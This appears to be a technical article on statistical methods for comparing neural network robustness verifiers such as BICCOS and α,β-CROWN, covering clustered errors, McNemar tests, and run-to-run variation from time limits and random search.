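A stronger verifier can raise the lower limit without any new images. For a CIFAR-10 network called CNN-B-Adv, Zhou and colleagues list an upper bound of 65% from attacks. BICCOS proved 54.5% of the images robust, and ERAN, an older verifier, proved 38%. The percentages come in half-point steps, which suggests that 200 images were tested. If so, the range for the network's robust share is 31.6% to 71.3% with ERAN's proofs and 47.6% to 71.3% with BICCOS's (own calculation).

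Results tables have long included the two figures needed for this calculation. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reported lower and upper bounds on the error under attack, and Chiu and colleagues print an attack upper bound beside each verified accuracy. Comparing the two figures first can catch mistakes, because verified accuracy cannot exceed the attack upper bound. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) points out that an earlier paper reported 96 of 100 digit images as verified for a network, although an attack showed that at most 92 could be robust.

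### Instances that share an image or a network

All these formulas assume independent draws. Many benchmarks instead test each image several times, for instance at several values of ε, and statisticians call the group of results from one image a cluster. If an image lies close to the border between two classes, the verifier will probably fail on all its instances. Four results from that image then contain less information than one result from each of four images.

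Miller gives a standard error that allows for this. Let s be the score of an instance, 1 or 0. For each cluster, add up the differences s − p̂, square the total, and sum the squares over all clusters:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of s − p̂ within the cluster)²)

If every cluster has one instance, this reduces to the binomial standard error. When instances in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, their differences tend to have the same sign, which makes the squared totals larger. On three language-model benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the simple ones. The largest ratio came from a benchmark with many questions about each passage.

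*FocusBranch* (2026) verifies robustness when only a few pixels may change. For one network, it started with 100 images, allowed three, four, five or six pixels to change, and skipped images with a known counterexample. It verified 90 of 90 images at three pixels, 70 of 72 at four, 52 of 57 at five and 29 of 46 at six. The pooled result is 241 of 265, or 90.9%, but the 265 instances come from about 90 images, so they are not independent. If every image left unverified at one setting stayed in the test set and remained unverified at all larger settings, the clustered standard error is 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 from the binomial formula (own calculation). It would be simpler to report each setting separately, so that each image counts at most once in each fraction and readers can see the fall from 100% to 63%.

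The design effect gives a quick estimate when the individual results are missing. With m instances per cluster and a correlation ρ between instances of the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose that 200 instances consist of 50 images at four settings each, with ρ = 0.5. The factor is 2.5, so the 200 instances are equivalent to 200/2.5 = 80 independent ones. For a certified fraction of 55%, the Wilson interval widens from 48.1–61.7% to 44.1–65.4%. A negative ρ would narrow the interval. ρ could be negative if the designers gave every image one easy and one hard setting, so that most images contributed one success and one failure.

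Confidence intervals can be much too narrow when the instances come from only a few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a language model on 100 maths problems generated from templates. With 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. With ten templates and ten variants of each, it was 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this coverage to 85%, which is still too low, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Qiu raised it to between 93% and 98% by estimating ρ from separate data and multiplying the width of the simple interval by the square root of the design effect. A verification researcher could try the same with earlier verifiers' results on the benchmark, if those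 are available for each instance.

The finite population correction can also matter far more with clusters, because it depends on the share of clusters drawn. In a coding test, Qiu drew eight of the ten eligible software projects, so the correction removed 80% of the variance between projects.

Results from the same network form a cluster only when the claim covers other networks of the same type. In that case, 100 images on each of two networks give only two clusters, which is too few for a useful interval no matter how many images the verifier checks.

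## Testing whether one verifier beats another on the same instances

On the 2024 CIFAR-100 benchmark, BICCOS verified 125 of 200 instances and an older method, GCP-CROWN, verified 119. Zhou and colleagues ran both inside α,β-CROWN with the same hardware and time limits. Both methods tighten the bounds in branch and bound by adding extra constraints called cutting planes. GCP-CROWN gets its cutting planes from a general-purpose optimisation program, while BICCOS derives them from parts of the search it has already finished.

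BICCOS leads by six of the 200 instances, or 3 percentage points. Reporting the lead on these instances requires no statistical test, but claiming that BICCOS would also lead on other images from the same source does. The two totals alone are not enough to run that test.

### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

The 95% Wilson interval is 55.6% to 68.9% for BICCOS and 52.6% to 66.1% for GCP-CROWN (own calculation). The intervals largely overlap, but that doesn't show that BICCOS's lead is just noise.

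The overlap rule is too strict even when each verifier runs on its own random sample. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the two fractions differ by more than 2 × 1.96 standard errors. But the difference between two independent fractions has a standard error √2 times that of each fraction, so a difference of √2 × 1.96 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level.

Running both verifiers on the same instances makes the rule stricter still. If a draw happens to contain many hard images, both totals fall, and most of this shared bad luck cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. In symbols, for certified fractions A and B,

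Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when the verifiers tend to succeed on the same instances. With two independent samples of 200, the 95% margin on the 3-point lead would be ±9.6 points. If BICCOS verified every instance that GCP-CROWN did and six more, the margin would be about ±2.5 points.

If two verifiers' confidence intervals don't overlap, that is good evidence that the verifiers differ, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. The verifiers may still differ if the intervals overlap.

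### Why only discordant pairs matter

Two verifiers can produce four combinations of results on an instance. The table shows one possible set of counts for these combinations on CIFAR-100. The counts are invented, but they add up to the published row and column totals.

| | GCP-CROWN verified | GCP-CROWN did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICCOS verified | a = 115 | b = 10 | 125 |
| BICCOS did not | c = 4 | d = 71 | 75 |
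| Total | 119 | 81 | 200 |

The difference between the certified fractions is

(a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n

The lead comes entirely from the b + c = 14 discordant pairs, the instances that exactly one verifier proved. The 115 instances that both proved cancel out, and the 71 that neither proved don't count toward either verifier's total.

If the benchmark's designers added 800 images that both verifiers can prove, the lead would shrink from 3 points to 0.6 points. But b and c would still be 10 and 4, so the evidence about which verifier is stronger would be the same.

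An author has to decide what "solves" means before counting discordant pairs. Only a proof counts as a success in a comparison of certified fractions, so the discordant pairs can differ from those in a comparison of the competition's "solved" counts.

### The exact test and the mid-p variant

McNemar's test asks how surprising the split of the discordant pairs would be if both verifiers could prove equal shares of the population. Under that assumption, a discordant pair is equally likely to favour either verifier, like the toss of a fair coin. With m = b + c discordant pairs, the exact two-sided p-value is

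p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, c)] / 2^m

where c is the smaller count and C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. If b and c are equal, p is 1. The sum is the chance that the trailing verifier wins c or fewer of the m pairs, and the factor of 2 is there because either verifier could have come out ahead. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if p is at most 0.05.

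For a split of 10 to 4, the sum is 1 + 14 + 91 + 364 + 1,001 = 1,471. Dividing by 2¹⁴ = 16,384 gives 0.090, and doubling gives p = 0.18. With 14 discordant pairs, two equally strong verifiers would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time.

The exact test is conservative because the counts are whole numbers. With 14 discordant pairs, a split of 11 to 3 gives p = 0.057, and the next possible split, 12 to 2, gives p = 0.013. A researcher who uses the 5% level therefore finds a significant difference only when the split is 12 to 2 or wider, so the actual false-alarm rate is 1.3%.

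The mid-p variant reduces this caution by counting only half the probability of the observed split before doubling:

mid-p = p − C(m, c) / 2^m

For a split of 10 to 4, the mid-p value is 0.12. When b is larger than c, the mid-p value equals the exact p-value for a split of b + 1 to c. In SciPy, `binomtest(10, 14).pvalue` returns the exact p-value for 10 to 4, and `binomtest(11, 15).pvalue` returns the mid-p value.

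In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated false-alarm rates at a nominal level of 5% for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs each.

| Test | Average false-alarm rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | none |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | none |
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29% |

The asymptotic test treats (b − c)/√(b + c) as a draw from a standard normal distribution. Fagerland and colleagues recommend it to anyone who can accept a false positive rate that is often slightly above 5%, and they recommend the mid-p test in any situation. They advise against the exact test and against the asymptotic test with a continuity correction, which behaves much like the exact test.

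Their advice matters most in close cases. In one of their medical examples, 21 children were examined before and after a transplant, and the discordant pairs split 7 to 1. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. In a study of 161 patients, the split was 16 to 6, with an exact p-value of 0.053 and a mid-p value of 0.035. Authors should choose the test before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives the conclusion they want. Mid-p is a sensible default. It has a good record of limiting false alarms but doesn't guarantee a limit, so the exact test is better for claims that need one.

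Machine-learning researchers already use these tests. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing clinical AI, describes McNemar's test as a way to compare two classifiers on one dataset. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses mid-p when there are fewer than 20 discordant pairs. After doubling the one-sided p-value, the paper's printed formula subtracts half of C(m, c)/2^m when it should subtract all of it. For a split of 7 to 1, this would give 0.055 instead of 0.039, so the difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

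### The six-instance rule

A lead of fewer than six instances can never reach the 5% level in the exact test, however large the benchmark is.

For a given lead, the strongest evidence comes from a split with no reversals, where a reversal is an instance that only the trailing verifier proves. Adding one win to each side leaves the lead unchanged but makes it less surprising, because a larger number of coin tosses produces larger gaps by chance. A lead of five has p = 0.0625 if the split is 5 to 0, 0.125 if it is 6 to 1 and 0.18 if it is 7 to 2. With no reversals and a lead of L, only the first term of the sum remains, so

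p = 2 × (1/2)^L

If one verifier solves every instance the other solves plus k more, the two-sided p-value from an exact McNemar test is 2^(1−k). This is 0.0625 for a lead of five and 0.031 for a lead of six, so six is the smallest such lead that is significant at the 5% level. The p-value doesn't depend on the total number of instances, so a lead of six is equally significant whether it amounts to 6 percentage points on a benchmark of 100 instances, 3 points on 200 or 0.6 points on 1,000.

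With mid-p, the smallest possible p-value for a lead of L instances is (1/2)^L, which is 0.0625 for a lead of four and 0.031 for a lead of five. Significance at the 0.05 level therefore requires a lead of at least five. The asymptotic test requires only four, since 4/√4 = 2 is just above 1.96, although the exact p-value for 4 to 0 is 0.125.

Six is a minimum, and every reversal raises the lead that a verifier needs (own calculation).

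| Reversals | Lead needed, exact test | Lead needed, mid-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 13 | 12 |
| 20 | 16 | 15 |

A reader can quickly apply the rule to any results table. For example, a gain of 2 percentage points on 200 images is a lead of four instances, and no split of the disagreements could make that lead significant by either the exact test or mid-p.

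### An interval for the difference

A p-value gives no indication of how large the difference might be. For that, score each instance +1 if only the first verifier proves it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference between the certified fractions, (b − c)/n, and the average squared score is (b + c)/n. The standard error of the difference is therefore

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

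Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a Wald interval. Like the Wald interval for a single fraction, it can have zero width, which happens here when there are no discordant pairs. A common fix is to add ½ to each of the four cells before the calculation, which increases b and c by ½ each and n by 2.

For a split of 10 to 4 on 200 instances, the adjusted values are 10.5, 4.5 and 202. The difference is 6/202 = 2.97 points, the standard error is √(15 − 36/202)/202 = 1.91 points, and the interval runs from −0.8 to 6.7 points. The interval contains zero, so the data are compatible with no difference, but also with a lead of more than 6 points.

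All five splits below fit the published totals of 125 and 119 (own calculation).

| BICCOS only to GCP-CROWN only | Exact p | Mid-p | 95% interval for the lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.4 to 5.5 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.1 to 5.9 |
| 10 to 4 | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.8 to 6.7 |
| 13 to 7 | 0.26 | 0.19 | −1.5 to 7.4 |
| 49 to 43 | 0.60 | 0.53 | −6.4 to 12.3 |

The last row is about what would occur if the two methods' successes were independent. That is very unlikely for two methods that share most of their code. The first four rows are all plausible, and they lead to different conclusions.

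The test and the interval both assume independent instances, so they usually overstate the evidence when a benchmark tests each image at several values of ε.

### What published totals can settle

Sometimes the totals limit the possible splits so tightly that a reader can do the test without results for each instance.

The comparison is easiest when one verifier solves every instance, because its rival cannot have solved one that it missed. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 150 instances of MalBeWare, a malware-classification benchmark, and NeuralSAT solved 146. The split must therefore be 4 to 0, which gives an exact p-value of 0.125. On the sentence-classification benchmark safeNLP, the totals were 1,080 and 1,070 out of 1,080, so the split is 10 to 0 and p = 0.002. The evidence for a difference is much stronger on safeNLP, even though the lead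 there is 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 on MalBeWare. The safeNLP difference is statistically significant but may be too small to matter to a user.

In other cases, the attack upper bound limits the number of reversals, meaning instances that only the trailing verifier proves. If both verifiers are sound, these instances have no counterexamples, so the leading verifier must have left them undecided. The number of reversals therefore cannot exceed the attack upper bound minus the leader's verified count.

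On the 2025 TinyImageNet benchmark, α,β-CROWN verified 137 instances and left 25 unknown, while NeuralSAT verified 116. NeuralSAT therefore verified at most 25 instances that α,β-CROWN did not, so the split of instances verified by only one tool lies between 21 to 0 and 46 to 25 in α,β-CROWN's favor. Even a 46 to 25 split gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the lead is significant in every case. On the 2025 CIFAR-100 benchmark, α,β-CROWN verified 100 instances and left 71 unknown, while NeuralSAT verified 87. This lead of 13 is significant only if NeuralSAT verified at most 12 instances that α,β-CROWN did not, which cannot be determined from the totals.

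The competition organisers publish a result file for every tool. To count the discordant pairs, a reader can match the rows of two files by network and property, mark each instance as verified or not for each tool, and count the rows where the marks differ.

The BICCOS results show how often totals alone are not enough to tell whether one verifier beats another. Zhou and colleagues give counts for the competition benchmarks and percentages for seven other networks, one trained on MNIST digits and six on CIFAR images. The percentages move in half-point steps, which suggests 200 images per network, so the counts below for those seven networks assume that number. The p-values cover every split that the attack upper bound allows (own calculation).

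| Benchmark or network | BICCOS | GCP-CROWN | Lead | Most reversals possible | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 125 | 119 | 6 | 43 | 0.031 to 0.60 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 140 | 134 | 6 | 17 | 0.031 to 0.43 |
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 151 | 141 | 10 | 2 | 0.002 to 0.013 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 98 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 97 | 96 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 97 | 95 | 2 | 9 | 0.50 to 0.82 |
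| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 112 | 109 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 109 | 98 | 11 | 21 | 0.001 to 0.17 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 124 | 117 | 7 | 3 | 0.016 to 0.092 |

BICCOS leads in all nine rows. On the MNIST network, its lead is significant for every possible split. Four of the other leads are three images or fewer and can't be significant. The remaining four depend on the number of reversals, the images that only the other verifier verified. On CNN-B-Adv, where BICCOS verified 54.5% and GCP-CROWN 49.0%, the lead of 11 images is significant with up to seven reversals, so it would probably remain significant if the reversals were counted. Running nine tests also raises the probability of at least one false positive.

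On the MNIST network, β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method that GCP-CROWN extends, verified 71.0% of the 200 images and GCP-CROWN verified 70.5%, a difference of one image. The exact p-value for a one-image difference is always 1, so this result is no reason to prefer either method on other images.

These comparisons use only methods that Zhou and colleagues ran themselves. Their tables also include figures copied from the 2022 and 2024 competition reports, which come from different hardware, and results for the verifier MN-BaB with a time limit of 600 seconds instead of 200. A discordant pair involving any of these results may reflect the computer or the time limit instead of the method.

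Authors could remove most of the uncertainty by also reporting how many instances both verifiers solved. For example, "BICCOS 125, GCP-CROWN 119, both 115" is enough to reconstruct the two-by-two table.

### When one method extends another

This kind of test does not use information about how the methods work, which matters when one method extends another. Suppose method A does everything that method B does and then makes a further attempt on the instances that B left undecided. If A proves every instance that B can prove, the share of the population that A can prove cannot be lower than B's, and one extra proof is enough to show that it is higher. The exact test would give p = 1 for a split of 1 to 0, because it allows for instances that only B proves, which cannot occur here.

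This argument is correct when its condition holds. Each extra proof also establishes that the property is true for its instance and that A found a proof where B did not, and no later sample can change either fact.

How often A will gain an instance elsewhere remains uncertain. When there are no reversals, the gain is a simple proportion, so its uncertainty can be given by a Wilson interval. One extra proof in 200 gives a range of 0.1% to 2.8% of the population, and six give 1.4% to 6.4%. A single extra proof is enough to show that A is stronger, but a user might never notice the difference. Neither result covers other types of network, on which the further attempt might never succeed.

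The condition may not hold, because BICCOS spends part of the time limit finding cutting planes. In theory, a valid cutting plane can only tighten a bound, and when BICCOS finds no useful ones it behaves much like ordinary branch and bound. But Zhou and colleagues found that its preliminary search for cutting planes adds about 2 to 10 seconds, and that strengthening them adds 3 to 20 seconds on hard instances. BICCOS could therefore run out of time on an instance that the simpler method proves after 95 of its 100 seconds.

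The same tables contain proof that extensions lose instances. GCP-CROWN extends β-CROWN, yet it verified fewer instances in three comparisons:

- 134 against 135 on the 2024 TinyImageNet benchmark;
- 69 against 70 on a 2022 benchmark that combines CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet;
- 70.5% against 71.0% on the MNIST network.

At least one reversal must have occurred in each case. In the first, the external program supplied no cutting planes for networks of that size, so GCP-CROWN was in effect running β-CROWN with some overhead. The average time rose from 28.9 to 31.6 seconds, and the lost instance may have been borderline.

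BICCOS shows the same pattern. Its basic version verified 76.5% of the MNIST images, which equals the attack upper bound. The default version, which can also use the preliminary search and the external cutting planes, verified 75.5%. If the network was tested on 200 images, the default version failed to verify at least two that the basic version verified.

An author who relies on the nesting argument should therefore report the number of reversals. Zero reversals support the argument, although zero in 200 instances is still compatible with a population rate of up to about 1.9% (the upper Wilson limit). If there are any reversals, the methods are not nested in practice and the ordinary test applies. Running B to its full time limit and then A on the instances B left unsolved would guarantee nesting, but the combination would use up to twice the time, so a fair comparison would give B the same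 total time.

### A non-significant result is not evidence of equality

A large p-value means that the data are compatible with no difference. They may be compatible with a large difference too.

On the 2024 CIFAR-100 benchmark, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN both verified 119 instances, so the exact p-value is 1 regardless of how many instances only one of them verified. If they verified the same 119, the adjusted 95% interval for the difference is ±1.0 percentage point. If each verified 20 that the other missed, the interval is ±6.2 percentage points. Only the first result would be good evidence that the methods are about equally strong on such images. In the second case, running both would verify 139 instances instead of 119.

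To support a claim of equality, an author needs to state in advance the largest difference that would not matter. If that margin is 2 points, the result supports the claim when the whole interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2. The interval of ±1.0 meets this condition, but the interval of ±6.2 does not. A benchmark of 100 or 200 instances will often be too small to show either a difference or its absence.

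A benchmark can also be too easy to reveal a difference between two verifiers. In 2025, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both solved every instance on seven of the 16 regular benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. These results show that both tools can handle problems of that difficulty, but with no discordant pairs, they provide no evidence about which would do better on harder ones. On that year's TinyImageNet benchmark, the two tools' proof counts differed by 21.

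## Measuring variation from random search and time limits

The paired tests use each verifier's answers from a single run. Some of those answers would change if the verifiers were run again on the same instances, which would add or remove discordant pairs. How often this happens depends on the sources of randomness in a run and how many answers they can change.

### Where chance enters a run

Chance enters first through the attack's random starting points. If each start has probability r of leading to a counterexample, R independent starts find one with probability

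1 − (1 − r)^R

For r = 1%, an attack with 100 starts succeeds 63% of the time, and one with 1,000 starts almost always does. An instance whose counterexample is hard to find can therefore be falsified in one run and unknown in the next. Some verifiers test sampled inputs instead. Kaulen and colleagues describe how NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first simulates the network on a fixed number of inputs. The same formula applies if NNV draws new inputs in each run.

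In branch and bound, the verifier scores the ReLU units it could split and picks the best. It may break ties arbitrarily, for example by choosing the unit that comes first in the file. A different early split leads to a different search tree, which can take much longer to finish. The order in which the verifier explores the tree matters less in β-CROWN, where branches share no information, than in BICCOS, where a cutting plane from one branch can tighten the bounds in all the others. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues explore the branches with the fewest splits first in BICCOS.

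Some verifiers also call a mixed-integer solver, a general-purpose program for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. These solvers break ties too, often with a random seed. GCP-CROWN runs one in parallel with its own search, so the timing of new cutting planes can depend on how busy the processor is. Other parallel programs have the same problem if their workers share results, because the workers may finish in a different order on each run.

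The time limit is measured in wall-clock time, so anything that slows the computer can change a result from proved to unknown. The competition corrects for each tool's start-up time, but it uses the shortest time measured on trivial networks. If a tool starts more slowly on a real instance, the extra seconds count against its time limit.

The effect of a slowdown depends on how many proofs finish close to the time limit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) covers general software verifiers run on neural network code with a 900-second limit. The verifiers' correct answers were spread fairly evenly over that period. If the spread were exactly even, a computer that took 5% longer on each run would lose about 4.8% of the correct answers (own calculation).

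Published average times can put an upper bound on how many proofs finished close to the time limit. For the CIFAR network CNN-A-Adv-4, BICCOS averaged 1.82 seconds per verified image. If it verified 97 images, as the percentages suggest, all the proofs together took about 177 seconds, so none came close to the 200-second limit. For CNN-B-Adv, 109 proofs averaged 17.76 seconds, so at most ten can have taken 190 seconds or more.

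### Why the proofs stay valid

A sound verifier can prove a property in different ways, but every completed proof covers the whole input region. Each split divides part of the region into cases that together cover that part, so the choice of which ReLU unit to split affects the size of the search tree but not the truth of the result. If a verifier proves a property in one run and times out in another, the property still holds.

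Random variation between runs can change an instance's result between verified and unknown, or between falsified and unknown, but not between verified and falsified. If one run proves the property and another finds a genuine counterexample, the verifier has a soundness error.

Bad luck in the attack also has little effect on the certified fraction. If the attack misses a counterexample, a sound verifier still cannot prove the property. The falsified count, the "solved" count and the attack upper bound may change, but the verified count changes only if the attack takes time that the verifier would have used for a proof in another run.

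### The borderline-instance model

Suppose that a verifier proves instance i with probability p_i in any one run, and that the results on different instances are independent. On a fixed list,

variance of the verified count = sum of p_i(1 − p_i)

An instance that the verifier always or never proves contributes nothing to the variance. The contribution is largest, at 0.25, when the probability of a proof, p_i, is 0.5. It falls to 0.09 when p_i is 0.1 or 0.9, and to about 0.01 when p_i is 0.01 or 0.99.

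Suppose a verifier always proves 100 of 200 instances, never proves 80, and independently proves each of the other 20 half the time. The expected count is 110. The variance is 20 × 0.25 = 5, so the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.2 instances (1.1 percentage points). About 96% of runs would give a count between 106 and 114.

Each instance contributes at most 0.25 to the variance, so the standard deviation is at most half the square root of the number of borderline instances. A standard deviation of five instances would require at least 100 such instances.

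This limit assumes that instances time out independently, which is false when a busy computer slows them all at once. In an extreme case, the computer is busy during half the runs, and all 20 borderline instances time out in those runs and succeed in the others. Each instance still has p_i = 0.5, but the count is either 100 or 120, so its standard deviation is 10 instances instead of 2.2.

### What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

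For a claim about other instances, the variance has two parts, as in Miller's formula for a single run. If the verifier runs R times on each of n randomly drawn instances and the author averages the results,

variance of the certified fraction = Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nR)

More runs reduce only the second term. More instances reduce both.

If we treat the example above as a random draw from a population with the same proportions, Var(p) is 0.2225 and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.025. Run-to-run variation is therefore 10% of the total variance for one run, and even unlimited repeats would lower the standard error only from 3.5 to 3.3 points.

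Repeats help much more when two verifiers run on the same instances, because pairing has already cancelled much of the variation in difficulty. Suppose that a second verifier has the same 20 borderline instances but never proves six of the 100 that the first always proves. The first has a true lead of 3 points. For a difference d = p − q between the two verifiers' probabilities,

variance of the lead = Var(d)/n + E[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(nR)

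Here Var(d) is 0.0291 and the second expectation is 0.05, so run-to-run variation makes up 63% of the variance for single runs. The standard errors are in percentage points (own calculation).

| Instances | Runs of each verifier | One certified fraction | Lead of one verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 5 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 200 | unlimited | 3.3 | 1.2 |
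| 400 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Running 1,000 instances once takes as many verification attempts as running 200 instances five times, but gives a smaller error in both columns. Repeats are worthwhile mainly when the benchmark is fixed and no more instances are available.

McNemar's test remains valid when each verifier is run only once. If one verifier ran twice on the list in the example, about ten instances would be discordant, and each would be equally likely to favour either run, as the test assumes. Run-to-run variation makes a real difference harder to detect because it adds discordant pairs that don't indicate which verifier is stronger.

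### Measurements on neural network verifiers

Direct measurements are scarce. The clearest comes from *SoundnessBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of hidden counterexamples. The paper reports tests of two versions of α,β-CROWN, one that splits ReLU units and one that splits the input region, on two small networks with five random seeds and a limit of 100 seconds per instance.

No outcome changed on the first network. On the second, both versions falsified between 55.6% and 66.7% of the instances with hidden counterexamples, depending on the seed, which is probably five or six instances out of nine. The developers attribute this variation to the attack's random starts. Both versions timed out on all the other instances of that network with every seed.

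The experiment gives little information about borderline proofs. Instances that always time out may be far too hard for the seed to matter, and the first network triggered a bug in how the verifier handled average pooling. One version wrongly verified every instance that had a hidden counterexample, on all five seeds. Repeating a run therefore doesn't reveal a false proof if the same bug occurs each time.

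The β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN results of Zhou and colleagues on the 2024 CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks are close to two runs of the same verifier, because GCP-CROWN had no cutting planes to add on those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Measure | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Verified, out of 200 | 119 | 119 |
| | Average time | 15.5 s | 19.3 s |
| | Average subproblems, hard instances | 1,886 | 1,884 |
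| TinyImageNet | Verified, out of 200 | 135 | 134 |
| | Average time | 28.9 s | 31.6 s |
| | Average subproblems, hard instances | 907 | 809 |

The totals differ by one instance out of 400, which suggests that run-to-run variation was small on these benchmarks, although changes in individual results could have cancelled out.

Even variation of one or two instances matters when authors test the parts of a verifier separately. Zhou and colleagues report that adding multi-tree search, their preliminary search for cutting planes, "significantly boosts performance". Their comparison of BICCOS with and without it covers ten benchmarks and networks. If each of the seven networks with only published percentages was tested on 200 images, multi-tree search gained one image on two of the ten, lost one or two instances on four, and made no difference on four. A second run of each version would have shown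 whether these differences exceed the variation between runs of the same version.

### Reruns of older baselines

Researchers often rerun an older verifier to compare it with a new one. Zhou and colleagues reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN for every experiment, on a server with one NVIDIA H100 GPU, so that newer hardware would not favour BICCOS. The gap between β-CROWN's original 2021 figures and the rerun does not measure run-to-run variation.

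At least three other things could cause such a gap. The original experiments predate the H100, and a GPU that is three times as fast can do as much work in 200 seconds as the older one did in 600. Developers may also have improved the code or its default settings. Finally, the time limits may differ, and they are not always known. For example, Zhou and colleagues copied ERAN's figures from the β-CROWN paper, which did not document the limit.

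A researcher can separate these causes by changing one at a time. Running the old code twice on the new computer measures run-to-run variation. Comparing the old and new code on that computer shows the effect of the software. Running the old code on both computers with the same time limit shows the effect of the hardware, including differences in rounding.

### Evidence from mixed-integer programming

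Researchers have studied run-to-run variation far more thoroughly in mixed-integer programming, whose solvers also use branch and bound. Lodi and Tramontani (2013), in *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming*, describe a 2008 example by Danna that uses a sports-scheduling problem called 10teams. The commercial solver CPLEX solved it without branching on a Linux computer. On another type of computer, the same version needed 1,426 search-tree nodes and took about 100 times as long.

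They trace much of this variation to imperfect tie-breaking. No score that is practical to compute can always separate the candidates for the next split, so small details determine which one is chosen. The solver's linear programs can also have several optimal solutions. *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026) explains that these solutions give the same bound but can lead the later search in different directions.

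A solver's performance can vary even if it makes no random choices. Reordering the rows and columns of a problem leaves its answer unchanged but may change which candidate the solver reaches first, according to *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021). Lodi and Tramontani report an experiment that ran the solver SCIP on 67 problems, each in 100 random orderings. The slowest run took 1.29 times as long as the fastest for the most stable problem and 915 times as long for the least stable. A verifier that returns identical answers for the same file may therefore perform differently if the units in that file are reordered.

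In the largest recent experiment, *When Solvers Get Moody* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) ran SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 problems from a standard library, with a four-hour time limit. It changed the random seed and the order of variables and constraints between runs. Results were stable on many problems but varied greatly on a minority.

One problem usually took well under a minute, but 11 of its 100 runs reached the four-hour limit. In the borderline model, its p_i is about 0.89. For another problem, no one had proved a solution optimal before, but 2 of its 100 runs did, one after about two minutes and the other after almost three hours. A researcher who looked for borderline instances only among those that finish close to the limit would miss both.

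Adegbindin and colleagues also ran the commercial solver Gurobi on 388 of the problems. The rank correlation between the two solvers' variability scores was only 0.40. A problem that is borderline for one solver may be stable for another, so a comparison of two verifiers needs repeated runs of each.

These results show how much branch and bound can vary, but the amount of variation may be different in neural network verification. Many verifiers compute bounds by bound propagation and never solve the linear programs whose multiple solutions cause some of the variation. β-CROWN's branches are also independent, which removes one way for small changes to spread. Verifiers that share cutting planes between branches or call a mixed-integer solver are more like the programs in these experiments.

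### How many runs, and on which instances

Two complete runs of each verifier are enough for a first estimate. If a run verifies instance i with probability p_i, two runs disagree on that instance with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). Half the number of disagreements is therefore an unbiased estimate of the variance of the verified count. If the runs disagree on ten of the 200 instances, the estimated variance is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.2 instances.

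The variance of one verifier's lead over another on a fixed list is the sum of the two verifiers' variances. If each verifier changed its answer on ten instances between two runs, each has an estimated variance of 5, and the lead in a single run has a standard deviation of √(5 + 5), or 3.2 instances. Averaging R runs of each verifier divides this by √R, which gives 1.4 instances for five runs and 1.0 for ten. Five runs are a reasonable choice when the lead is less than about twice its single-run standard deviation. More runs would add little if two runs agree on every instance or the lead is much larger than the variation.

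Every run should have the same time limit, and the researcher should alternate between the verifiers so that periods of heavy load on the machine affect both. For a solver with a seed setting, Gurobi recommends running the same model many times with different seeds. Of the four verifiers tested in SoundnessBench, only α,β-CROWN accepted a seed as an input. For the others, a researcher can rerun the program unchanged, which still measures timing effects, or reorder the network's hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights, which leaves the network's function unchanged apart from rounding.

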